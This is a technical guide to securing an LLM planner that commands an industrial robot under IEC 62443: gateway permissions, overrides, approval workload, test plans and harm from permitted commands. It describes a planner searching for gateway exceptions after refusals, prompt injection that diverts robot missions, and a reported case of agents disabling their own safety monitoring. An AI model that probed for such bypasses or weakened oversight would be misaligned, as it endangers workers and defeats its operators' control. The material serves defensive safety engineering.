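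CENELEC's draft describes a manual override of automated mechanisms. A planner is such a mechanism, so this most naturally means that the supervisor takes control away from it. During the override, the gateway should accept only the read commands and "stop" from the planner, and a person should move the arm.

An override can accidentally give the planner more permissions. Suppose the gateway allows an action only if both the planner and the operator have permission for it, and the planner has "write parameter" but the operator does not. If a supervisor gives the operator that permission for ten minutes, the planner can also change parameters during that time. The gateway should apply an override only to commands from the pendant or control panel, not to requests from the chat window.

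Some owners will want the planner itself to free the bracket. In that case, the override should specify one command, one region and a number of moves, and leave the speed and force limits in place.

An override should also end when somebody changes the mode or a protective stop occurs. If the arm is still inside the forbidden box, the gateway would then block every move, including moves that would take it out. The integrator can provide a tested retreat skill, or a technician can move the arm out with the pendant. Parameters changed during the override keep their new values, so the gateway should compare the controller's settings with a saved copy before production resumes.

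Robot safety engineers also use "override" to mean bypassing a protective device, such as a scanner, and ISO has clauses on this in Part 2. A supervisor override under IEC 62443 changes what a user may command but does not permit anyone to bypass the scanner.

### Can a planner be one of two approvers?

Dual approval (RE 4) is mandatory only at SL 4. CENELEC advises against it when an immediate response is needed, so a stop command should never wait for a second person's approval. The example cell could voluntarily use dual approval for rare changes with lasting effects, such as a new speed limit in the gateway, a new program or a change to the safety configuration.

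Read literally, the draft allows a planner to be one of the approvers, because the clause does not require two people. A practical argument for allowing this is that a planner is available at 3 a.m. and can compare a proposed speed limit with thousands of past moves, which no colleague would do.

A planner acting as an approver will often be approving a change it proposed itself. If two people each independently overlook one bad change in ten, one in a hundred gets through. If a planner that approves all its own proposals replaces one of those people, one in ten of its bad proposals gets through, the same as with a single approver. A second copy of the model helps less than a second person would, because both copies may make the same mistake or follow the same planted instructions.

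It is better to let software refuse a change but not approve one, because a wrong approval can damage the cell, whereas a wrong refusal causes some delay. Two people approve a change, and an automatic check can still block it if it breaks a fixed rule.

The two people need separate accounts and must approve the same values. An operator who types "go faster" has not approved a limit of 600 mm/s. The approval screen should show the old and new values stored in the gateway, not the planner's explanation of them. The approval should lapse if any value changes.

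### How many decisions a person can review

The number of decisions a human approver must make depends heavily on what they approve. The table is based on an eight-hour shift and ten seconds for each decision.

| What a person approves | Decisions per shift | Total review time |
|---|---|---|
| Every skill call, one every 5 seconds | 5,760 | 16 hours |
| Every move in a slower cell, two a minute | 960 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
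| Every job of twenty brackets | 96 | 16 minutes |
| Every "move arm to position", three an hour | 24 | 4 minutes |
| Every change to a limit | Perhaps 3 | 30 seconds |

An operator cannot approve every skill call at the example cell's normal pace. In the slower cell, a new request arrives every 30 seconds, so the operator can approve every call only by doing little else. If the robot waits ten seconds for each answer, a 30-second cycle becomes 40 seconds and output falls by a quarter. Reviewing a change to a limit should take far longer than ten seconds, and with three such changes a shift, the approver can spend several minutes on each.

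The quality of operators' approval decisions matters as well as the time they take. CISA warns that false alarms add to operators' cognitive load, distract them and can lead to further errors. It also warns that people who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed. Approval requests create similar conditions, because an operator who has approved 400 correct moves in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

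CISA does not quantify these effects, which would differ between cells anyway, so an owner who relies on approvals should measure them. The gateway can occasionally show the operator a bad request, such as a target inside the fixture, and record the answer. It must discard the test request even if the operator approves it. The owner needs a fair number of tests, because an operator who catches all ten test requests could still be missing up to about a quarter of bad ones, at 95 percent confidence. Catching thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10 percent.

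Watching the arm with a hand on the stop button is not an adequate substitute. If a person takes one second to react, an arm moving at 500 mm/s travels half a metre in that time, then another 125 mm while it brakes. CISA also urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. For AI that is actively updating control logic, it suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to create points where a person intervenes. That fits a gateway that handles routine moves by rule, without approval for each one, and calls a person when the planner reaches a limit or someone wants to change a limit. Approving every move still makes sense for the first hour after an update to the planner, when mistakes are more likely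 and the operator is paying attention.

The same guidance gives owners little support for using a language model to command a robot. It places language models mainly in business systems, working on data exported from the plant, and predictive models closer to the machines. An owner who uses a language model to command a robot anyway should set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI control and keep conventional automation or manual operation available, as the guidance advises. In the example cell, a fixed program for the most common bracket would let production continue with the planner switched off. Operators should run that program regularly, because CISA also warns that people who depend on AI can lose the skills to work without it.

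## Testing the limits and reading a certificate

The example cell now has a permission table, a command gateway and rules for each operating mode. An assessor must still check whether they work. The standard's evaluation method applies to single products, so it helps the assessor read the robot controller's certificate, but the cell needs its own test plan.

### How an evaluator judges a product

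In January 2025, IEC published its method for evaluating products against part 4-2 as a technical specification, IEC TS 62443-6-2. The European edition, CENELEC's *CLC/IEC TS 62443-6-2:2025* (2025), has the same text. Suppliers, owners and certification companies can use the method, which is meant to help different evaluators reach the same verdict on the same product.

The evaluator first reviews the threats the supplier considered, the protection the supplier expects from the product's surroundings, and the requirements the supplier selected as a result. The evaluator then reviews the design documents, user guidance and test results. If any evaluation activity is inconclusive, the product cannot pass.

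For each requirement, the supplier has to state whether the product meets it alone, through the system around it, or either way. A controller can therefore meet CR 2.1 RE 1, the requirement to limit software users, "by system integration", in which case the integrator's gateway has to refuse unauthorized commands.

The supplier must also show that it developed the product under part 4-1, the standard for secure development, at maturity level 3 or higher. Few integrators who write a gateway for one cell could show this. Part 4-1 may not even be meant for them, because CENELEC's draft amendment, *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), applies to companies that develop and maintain products, not integrators. An integrator can still use the evaluation criteria as a checklist, but should not describe the gateway as evaluated under the specification.

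CENELEC's 2026 draft amendment to part 4-2 contains a longer version of the method, built on its applicability rules, evidence lists and acceptance criteria.

The applicability rule determines whether a requirement covers a given product or interface, and the evaluator has to examine the supplier's reason for each requirement the supplier leaves out. RE 1 applies to each authentication capability of the product. Read literally, it does not apply to a port that has no login. CR 1.2, on identifying software, covers such a port from SL 2, but it belongs to FR 1. A controller could therefore reach level 2 for use control but only level 1 for authentication because one of its ports is open to any program. An assessor should ask for both levels.

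The draft calls its lists of evidence informative, but its binding annex on evaluation requires the evaluator to check that at least the listed evidence is available. For RE 1, the supplier would have to describe how authorization works for software, even though the acceptance criterion mentions only human users. This only partly makes up for that omission, because the evaluator still judges the test methods against the criterion.

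Another annex describes 21 security test modules in three grades, plus an optional one. The supplier chooses the grade from its risk assessment. Grade 1 mostly tests the product from outside, without a login. Grade 2 adds tests with valid credentials, and grade 3 adds manual attacks by experienced testers. A planner has valid credentials, so a buyer should look for at least grade 2.

The annex letters may still change. DIN, the German standards body, began a project for the amendment in July 2026. The project's abstract places the evaluation method in Annex C, while the draft has it in Annex B. A contract should therefore cite the method by its title.

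### Evidence to collect for a planner

Before testing anything, the assessor of the example cell should ask the integrator for these documents:

- A list of all interfaces on the gateway, the robot controller and the planner's PC, with their protocols. CENELEC's evidence for CR 1.2 includes old or insecure protocols that a supplier keeps for compatibility.
- The planner's identity on each interface, how it proves that identity, and how the owner can revoke it.
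- The permission table, with its version and the name of the person who approved it.
- The gateway's rule file, with the reason for each limit.
- The list of events that the gateway logs, the format of a record, and the accounts that can turn logging off.
- The controller supplier's description of how finely its permissions divide. The 2019 edition of part 4-2 expects this in the product documentation.

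The first two documents are best read together. If an interface has no entry for the planner's identity, the integrator should be able to show that the planner can't reach it. If the planner can reach that interface, anything it sends there bypasses the permission table.

### The 36 basic tests

The tester should send the requests from a script that uses the planner's certificate and runs under the planner's account. Asking the planner in the chat window to load a program is a poor test, because the model may decline and never send the request to the gateway. If the cell also checks the permissions of the person behind a request, the script should attach an administrator's token, so that any refusal has to come from the planner's own permissions.

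For the first run, the tester can replace the robot controller with a simple program that records everything it receives, so a wrongly forwarded "change safety limits" command does no damage. The tester then repeats the run on the real controller with nobody in the cell, using harmless values such as the payload value already set.

The first 24 tests try each command once. The gateway must forward or answer the 15 that the table grants and refuse the other nine. The tests of granted commands are needed because a gateway that refused everything would pass the nine refusal tests.

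The other 12 tests cover the four values that the gateway limits.

| Value | At the limit: accept | Beyond it: refuse | Malformed: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | 500 mm/s | 501 mm/s | The special value "not a number" |
| Acceleration | Field left out, so the gateway adds 1,000 mm/s² | 1,001 mm/s² | The word "high" |
| Gripper force | 60 N | 61 N | Empty field |
| Tool position | 1,200 mm along the box | 1,201 mm along the box | Only two coordinates |

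In total, the gateway should accept 19 requests and refuse 17. These 36 tests are a minimum, because speed and force also have lower limits and the box has five other sides. Testing those seven limits in the same way adds 14 tests, which brings the total to 50.

The gateway can refuse a command for reasons unrelated to the planner's permissions. The integrator has disabled the six configuration commands during production, so the gateway would refuse "load program" even if someone had granted it to the planner by accident. The tester should repeat those six tests after a technician has enabled the commands for maintenance. A typing error in the script can also cause a refusal. The tester can check for this by sending the identical request from an account that has the permission. The gateway should accept that request unless the command is "restart controller", which the integrator has switched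 off for everyone.

The tester also has to check what reaches the controller, because a faulty gateway could reply "refused" and still forward the command.

Some faults appear only in a particular state of the cell, so the test plan should include the joint move that starts and ends inside the box but swings 50 mm outside it, and a 20 N grip on a 3 kg part. Every command can be tested in every operating mode, because 24 commands and three modes give only 72 combinations. The gateway should accept 33 of these, 15 in automatic and 9 in each of the two manual modes.

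### Credentials, log records and other routes

All 36 tests use a valid certificate and the intended route to the robot. The next tests cover cases where the certificate is no longer valid, the log is incomplete or the planner finds another route.

| Test | Correct result | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the planner's certificate during a session, then request "pick part" | The gateway refuses the request | The arm keeps picking until the session ends |
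| Send "stop" with the revoked certificate | The arm stops | The arm keeps moving, and the log shows a certificate error |
| Connect with a certificate in the planner's name from an untrusted issuer | The gateway refuses the connection | The log shows an ordinary session by the planner |
| Compare the script's 36 requests with the log | 36 matching records, 17 of them refusals | None in the cell; only the comparison reveals it |
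| Stop the logging service | The gateway refuses the planner's commands, if the owner chose that | The robot works normally and leaves no record |
| Try every port on the robot controller from the planner's PC | No port answers | A port answers, and commands sent there never appear in the gateway's log |
| Start the commissioning tool from the planner's account | The operating system blocks it | The log attributes the planner's commands to the tool |

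An owner who waits for visible trouble will miss several of these failures. The certificate test also depends on how the cell revokes access. If the gateway relies on certificates expiring instead of checking for revocation, a revoked planner in the example cell could keep sending commands for up to 12 hours. The owner should either accept that delay in writing or disable the planner's account at the gateway as well.

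The port test is stricter than its counterpart in CENELEC's draft, where a product passes if a scan finds no undocumented open ports. In the cell, the planner's PC should not be able to reach any port on the controller, because even a documented port can be a way around the gateway.

### What random testing adds

A tester writes tests only for mistakes someone has thought of. Random requests can reveal others, such as a speed check that fails only when the target position has a negative coordinate.

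Suppose a script generates 3,000 random requests that the rules forbid, and the gateway refuses them all. If the gateway wrongly accepts a fraction p of such requests, and the requests are independent, the chance of 3,000 refusals is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percent, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a planner that sent 50 similar forbidden requests a day would get one through about every 20 days.

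The bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test requests. If the script picks targets evenly from a cube four metres wide around the arm, only about two of the 3,000 will be within 10 mm of the box, where a rounding error would matter. A better test would draw perhaps half the targets from close to the limits and vary the starting position and the mode.

The bound is much weaker evidence about a planner that searches for an exception. An engineer might once have used a height of 9,999 mm to mean "keep the current height", and the gateway might still skip the box check for that value. Random targets from the four-metre cube would never include that value. A planner could find it in an old program or a manual, try it after a refusal, and then use it for every move. Its forbidden requests would then succeed every time, although the 0.1 percent bound for random requests would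 still be correct.

More random tests would not help with such an exception. A better test is to connect the planner to the stand-in controller, give it a task that it can't finish without a forbidden command, return the reason for each refusal, and let it try for several hours. Any forbidden command that gets through is a fault to fix, but if none does, the test still doesn't give a failure rate, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. People should try as well, preferably with access to the gateway's source code. For manual testing of products, CENELEC's draft calls for testers to document their experience, the kinds of attack they covered and the time they spent, which would be sensible for a cell too.

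Fuzzing, which means sending invalid or random data to see how a product reacts, tests for crashes rather than wrong permissions. The draft suggests at least eight hours of fuzzing for each interface and protocol, and a product fails if it crashes or restarts. A gateway that crashes during a move can no longer send "stop" if the arm leaves its path, so the tester should also check what the arm does when the gateway fails.

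### What a product certificate shows

Independent certification bodies issue the certificates. IEC does not certify products, and IEC TS 62443-6-2 does not define a certification scheme, so the value of a certificate depends partly on the scheme under which it was issued.

Part 4-2 covers only capability levels, according to CENELEC's catalogue, so a certificate can't show which permissions an installer gave the planner. The tests in the cell provide that evidence, but 36 passes do not establish SL 2 for use control, which also includes requirements such as the session lock.

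The certificate also depends on the product's stated use and the protection the supplier expects around it. CENELEC notes that this protection can limit which threats apply to the product. If a supplier assumes that the controller is on an isolated network where only technicians connect, the evaluator may reasonably leave out attacks from other programs on that network. An integrator who connects a planner's PC to that network is using the controller outside those assumptions.

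For example, the draft allows a product to skip the network load test if it always operates behind a firewall or another device that limits traffic, and if the manual states this for customers. A planner that streams 100 target positions a second from the controller's side of the firewall could expose a weakness that nobody tested for.

A buyer should ask for the evaluation report as well as the certificate. Under the technical specification, the report includes the results for each requirement and a vulnerability analysis. For a planner, the important details are the software version, the levels for FR 1 and FR 2, the stated use, the requirements the product meets only through system integration, and the test grade if the evaluator used one. A buyer of KUKA's SL 2 controller should ask for these details too.

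### When to repeat the tests

A script can run the 36 tests in a few minutes, so the owner can repeat them often. The owner chooses which slower tests to run based on what has changed.

| Change | What it may affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | What the planner tries after a refusal | The search for exceptions, and the 36 tests |
| New skill | The permission table and the gateway's rules | The 36 tests, plus the new command and its parameters |
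| Controller firmware update | Open ports, services, accounts and the effect of commands | The 36 tests on the real controller, and the port test |
| New gateway software or rules | Any decision the gateway makes | All of them, including the random requests |
| New gripper or longer parts | Force limits and the size of the box | The value tests |
| Network change | Routes around the gateway | The port and certificate tests |

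A new model can't by itself change the results of the 36 tests, since the script sends the requests without the model. The tests are still worth running, because whoever installed the model may also have changed an account, a key file or a firewall rule on the PC. The search for exceptions matters more after this kind of update, because a more capable model may find a route that its predecessor missed, even if nobody has touched the gateway.

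A new skill can change the expected results of existing tests as well as add new ones. If an engineer writes the "set part aside" skill and the integrator then withdraws "move arm to position", the gateway should refuse a command it used to accept. The tester should keep the expected results in a separate file from the gateway's rules, because a script that read them from the rule file would treat any mistake there as correct.

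Firmware updates are easy to miss when a supplier's technician installs them during a service visit. Two requirements in CENELEC's draft can help. CR 7.6 requires a product to let users inspect its current network and security settings. From SL 3, the product must also produce a machine-readable report of its security settings, which a script can compare with the report from the last test. CR 7.8 requires a product, from SL 2, to supply information about itself for an inventory, and this information can include its software version. The gateway could read that version at start-up and refuse the planner's motion commands if it differs from the version in the last test record.

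## Harm done with permitted commands

The example cell can pass every test in its plan and still wreck parts, because most of those tests check that the gateway refuses forbidden requests. Use control establishes who is sending a command and whether that user may send it. No clause of FR 2 covers whether the command is sensible at that moment.

### Two permitted commands and a dropped part

Suppose the gateway's box starts 600 mm above the floor and extends 100 mm past the edge of the table at one end. The gripper is holding a 3 kg part. The planner requests a straight move at 400 mm/s to (1150, 400, 400) in the box's coordinates. The gateway forwards the request because the speed is below the limit and the path stays inside the box and clear of the fixture. The planner then sends "open gripper", which the permission table also allows. The part falls 1 m and hits the floor with about 29 joules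 of energy (3 × 9.81 × 1).

The speed limit does not protect against this fall. The same part moving at the 500 mm/s limit has only 0.375 joules of kinetic energy, so the fall releases almost 80 times as much.

A planner could do this simply because the tray for rejected parts is full. It may look for another free spot, but its only camera points down into the bin, so it can't see where the table ends. Unlike in the confused deputy problem, everyone involved has the permissions they need, so the log would show two correct decisions.

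Allowing "open gripper" only during the right job step would have prevented this drop, but a cell can meet SL 2 for use control without this restriction.

In office software, too, actions that are permitted individually can cause harm in combination. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a file reader and a web client that each pass their own security check but together let an agent send an internal document to an outside server. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may chain actions in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a minor error into a major one.

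### Why a list of bad sequences would not work

The planner can issue 282 million different sequences of ten task commands. Reviewing them at one per second would take a person about nine years without a break. That count ignores the values in the commands. At a resolution of one millimetre, "move arm to position" can specify any of 576 million points inside the box.

Even unlimited time would not solve the problem, because the same sequence can be right or wrong depending on the arm's position. About 49 million of the sequences contain "move arm to position" followed immediately by "open gripper". The integrator can't ban that pair, since the planner uses it to put tangled parts in the tray. The same pair drops a part on the floor if the position is wrong, and a list of command names doesn't include positions.

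### Rules that depend on the state of the cell

A rule that refers to the cell's state can make this distinction. For example, it can accept "open gripper" only if the gripper is empty or is above the fixture or the tray. Such rules are also far easier to review than sequences. If ten yes-or-no facts describe the cell, such as "the gripper holds a part" and "the clamp is closed", it has 1,024 possible states. With seven commands, there are 7,168 combinations of state and command, most of which an engineer can review in groups.

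*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies this idea to software agents. Each tool has a list of facts that must hold before the agent can use it, and the system hides a risky tool until certain authorization facts also hold. In the example cell, the planner would not see "open gripper" until the gripper was in a suitable place, so it would waste fewer attempts. The gateway would still have to check the command, because the planner might remember it and send it while it was hidden.

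Enforcing some rules also requires a record of what has already happened, such as how many parts are in the tray. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that exceeded its user's consent in 22 of 60 runs by combining steps that were each permitted. A guard that checked the combination prevented every case, while one that checked only whether each step belonged to the task made no measurable difference.

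Pandey and colleagues also prove that some violations cannot be detected from any single run. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when someone is free but not why they are busy. If the slots it offers depend on the reason, an observer can detect this only by comparing runs. A monitor that sees one run at a time must either miss such violations or raise false alarms. A dropped bracket is easier to detect because it shows up in a single run.

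To write state rules, an engineer first needs a list of the ways a command can do harm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that sorts unsafe commands into a few types. The table shows these types for the example cell.

| Type of unsafe command | Example in the cell | What the gateway can do |
|---|---|---|
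| Omitted | The planner places a bracket and never closes the clamp | Refuse the next step until the clamp closes |
| Issued in an unsafe state | "Open gripper" beyond the edge of the table | Refuse it, if it knows the arm's position |
| Mistimed or misordered | The clamp closes before the gripper has withdrawn | Refuse it, if sensors show where the gripper is |
| Wrong duration | The gripper holds a part for an hour while the planner waits for an answer | Call an operator after a time limit |

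An omitted command is the hardest case to handle, because permission rules apply only to commands the planner sends. If a part is slipping and the planner doesn't send "stop", the gateway would need its own sensor to detect the slip and its own authority to stop the arm.

State rules also cover only the hazards somebody has thought of, and *Physical AI* acknowledges that STPA cannot guarantee a complete analysis. An engineer who wrote a rule for the table's edge may not have thought about the tray filling up. With eight brackets already in the tray, the rule would let the planner release a ninth, which could slide off the pile onto the floor. The gateway could count the parts, but the count would be wrong as soon as an operator took two out by hand.

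Measurements can also be out of date. At 500 mm/s, the arm travels 50 mm in a tenth of a second, so a position reading that old can show the gripper above the tray when it has already passed the edge. When the gripper is holding a part, the gateway should therefore accept "open gripper" only if the arm is stationary.

Correctly refusing a command can also leave the cell stuck. If the tray is full and the gripper is not allowed to open anywhere else, the arm has to hold the part until somebody arrives, which is usually better than dropping it.

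A language model could help with the analysis. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, a system that has a model list the foreseeable hazards of a robot task, then produces a "safety contract" for monitoring the task as it runs. This could save an engineer time, but the model may miss the same hazards as the planner, so the engineer still has to review the result.

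### How often language models plan harmful actions

The dropped part is invented, but researchers have measured how often language models produce plans that would work and would also cause harm.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 12,279 robot tasks and compares 23 models on 1,044 of the harder ones. The models received a formal description of the scene, the goal and the available actions. It included facts such as "a child is near the table", but did not state which actions were dangerous. A program checked each plan by fixed rules. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous because of the child, while putting it in a drawer is safe.

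The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of the tasks, but about 28 percent of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its workable plans caused harm. Among 18 open models of very different sizes, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, while a measure of how often they avoided danger stayed between 38 and 57 percent. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

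These rates would probably be lower for ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 1,044 tasks for their difficulty. Some of the dangers, such as interrupting a church service, were social and would not arise in a robot cell.

A second benchmark tests separately whether models recognize dangerous actions and whether they avoid them. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) first asked nine models whether single household actions were safe, using 1,000 examples. They then gave the models 243 longer tasks, which averaged 12 hazards per scene and about 22 steps per task. Every task had at least one safe plan.

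| Model | Unsafe single actions recognized | Long tasks completed safely, no safety guidance | Long tasks completed safely, best prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

The best prompting combined examples of safe plans with written guidelines and, for Gemini and Claude, a review of the plan before execution. It helped a great deal, so an owner should include the cell's hazards in the planner's instructions. But even in the best result, more than a fifth of the tasks were unsafe or unfinished.

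The gap between the second column and the others suggests having a separate model check each action, but Gemini also rejected about 23 percent of the safe actions. At the example cell's pace of 5,760 skill calls a shift, that rate would mean about 1,300 wrong refusals. A model might still be useful for checking a few rare commands, such as "move arm to position", with fixed rules for everything else.

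Besides making its own mistakes, a planner can be manipulated into misusing permitted commands. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) tested whether instructions planted in the input of two fairly small models would make them depart from a robot's assigned mission. The models did so in 109 of 240 trials. Many such departures are physically harmless, such as delivering a package to the wrong room, so a check for collisions or excessive speed would not catch them. A separate check compared each action with a signed description of the mission and rejected all 109. In the example cell, a similar check could stop the planner from loading long brackets when the operator had asked for short ones, even though "pick part" is a permitted command for both.

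Farag et al. and Zhang et al. both tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well plan more safely. None of the three studies involved a real industrial robot. They are good evidence that skill at planning doesn't guarantee safe plans, but they can't provide a failure rate for a particular robot cell.

### Which security level fits a planner

The security levels classify misuse by the means, resources, skills and motivation behind it. CENELEC's draft attributes the misuse to "entities", which can include a planner. But a capable planner matches a different level on each factor.

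| Factor | A capable planner | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Valid credentials and the commands it may use | SL 2 (simple means) |
| Resources | Hours of attempts at little cost | SL 3 (moderate resources) |
| Skills | Possibly expert | SL 3 or 4 (skills specific to control systems) |
| Motivation | None in the ordinary sense | SL 1, if any |

The entry for skills would have seemed exaggerated a year ago. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. That result may not carry over to a robot cell, and a small model on an industrial PC may have far less skill. But an update can replace a small model with an expert one overnight, so the owner should reassess the skills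 entry with every new model.

Motivation is harder to assess. It presumably belongs in the description because it affects how long an attacker will keep trying, but a planner may keep trying without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence but could not satisfactorily explain it. For a planner, it makes more sense to assess persistence than motivation. The owner can measure persistence by recording how often the planner tries again after a refusal and which other routes it tries.

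On this reading, an owner who wants to stop a capable planner from getting around its limits should plan for SL 3 skills and resources, even if no one intends harm. Some SL 3 requirements help with this, such as a unique identity for each program and a limit on sessions.

The use control requirements would not have stopped the planner from dropping the 3 kg part, even at a higher security level. From SL 2 upward, they are meant to reduce circumvention, but the planner was permitted to open the gripper and so did not circumvent anything. Dual approval at SL 4 might catch a few rare commands, but nobody can approve every opening of the gripper. The owner should therefore give harm by permitted commands its own entry in the risk assessment, with its own countermeasures, and not expect a higher security level to cover it.

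### What use control is for

A defender of the standard could reply that use control was never meant to judge intent or good sense. CENELEC's draft supports this, giving the goal as protecting against "unauthorized actions" by verifying that a user has the necessary privileges. A technician with permission to open the gripper can also drop a part on the floor, but that would not be a failure of access control.

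This is a correct interpretation of the standard. An assessor should not fail a cell under SR 2.1 because its planner dropped a part. Access control also works partly because it is simple. If a check depends only on the user and the command, the same pair always produces the same result, and a tester can cover all 24 commands in minutes. Testing becomes much harder once the result also depends on sensors and the history of the job.

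The comparison with the technician is a weaker reason to rely on permissions alone. A plant gives a technician permissions after training, and the technician can see the edge of the table, knows that a falling part can hurt someone, and will probably ask before doing something odd. These protections lie outside the access control system, and a planner has weaker versions of them or none. Farag and colleagues' results suggest that a model can identify an action as dangerous and still include it in a plan.

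The other foundational requirements don't cover this kind of harm either. Input validation under FR 3 concerns the values in a command, and FR 6 mostly provides evidence afterward. The risk of a dropped part therefore belongs in the machine safety risk assessment, which a different team often carries out. The security assessor may accept the cell because every command was authorized, and the safety assessor may accept it because the scanner keeps people away from the arm. Both can be right about their own standards without having considered what happens when the gripper opens in the wrong place. One person should be responsible for reviewing the planner's permitted commands with both teams.

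Use control can still provide the mechanism, because the gateway can enforce a rule about the cell's state when it checks permissions.

### What the safety functions cover

Another reply is that the safety functions limit physical harm whoever sends the commands. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, says the key question for factories is whether safety-certified control layers can constrain what such models decide.

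Safety layers such as the safety controller can prevent harm from permitted commands when they measure the hazard involved. The safety controller stops the arm when a person is in the scanned area, whether the planner has misread an image, followed a planted instruction or found an ingenious sequence of commands. This protection is more dependable than any permission table, and it doesn't weaken as models become more capable, provided that the planner can't reach the safety controller or change its settings.

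Safety functions cannot prevent a permitted command from causing harm when they have nothing to measure. No safety sensor in the example cell checks whether the gripper is about to release a part in the wrong place. Stopping the arm once the part is falling is useless, because the part reaches the floor in less than half a second.

A protective stop may not prevent the robot from dropping a part. Suppose a person steps into the scanned area while the arm is holding a part beyond the table's edge. The arm stops, but in some cells the gripper can still open because the integrator didn't include it in the stop. If the planner then sends "open gripper", the part could land on the person's foot. The gateway should refuse every command except "stop" and the read commands until somebody resets the cell, but the gateway is ordinary software, so it is better for the safety controller to keep the gripper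 closed as well.

Much of the possible harm is also to objects rather than people. The planner can make the robot crush one bracket against another, scratch the fixture or load the wrong parts all night without coming near a person. A robot's safety functions are least likely to cover this kind of harm. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models also did worst on tasks that endangered surrounding objects or the environment. At least one model produced an unsafe plan for 74 percent of these tasks, compared with 65 percent of the tasks that endangered people.

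### What fewer permissions achieve

Least privilege reduces the damage from mistakes it can't prevent. According to ASD's ACSC, the privileges an organization gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* gives an example with no attacker. An engineer asks an AI agent to make a laptop run faster. The agent deletes large files that appear unused, including production records on a shared drive, which the plant needs to keep for compliance. The article recommends applying the least privilege, roles and network zones of IEC 62443 to limit such damage. Read-only access to the records would have prevented the deletion, but if the engineer's job included deleting old records, the account would have had a legitimate permission that still let the agent delete them.

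In the example cell, replacing "move arm to position" and the two gripper commands with the "set part aside" skill leaves the planner with five task commands. These form about 9.8 million sequences of ten commands, roughly 29 times fewer than before. More importantly, the planner can no longer drop a part beyond the edge of the table, because the gripper now opens only inside tested skills.

A shorter list of commands may also improve the planner's choices. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, the share of tasks that seven models completed safely fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The integrator should therefore remove refused commands from the planner's instructions as well as block them at the gateway, unless the planner needs to know about a command to ask a person for it.

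Permitted commands can still do damage. The integrator can't withdraw "place part" because the task depends on it, but if the fixture already holds a bracket, the skill will press a second one into it. An engineer can have the skill check the fixture's sensor before the arm moves, which protects the fixture from every caller, including a technician at the control panel. A humanoid robot that a planner commands joint by joint has no skills that could include such a check. Its owner has to rely on state rules for the whole movement, on whatever the safety functions can sense, and on giving the robot only work where a dropped object does little harm.
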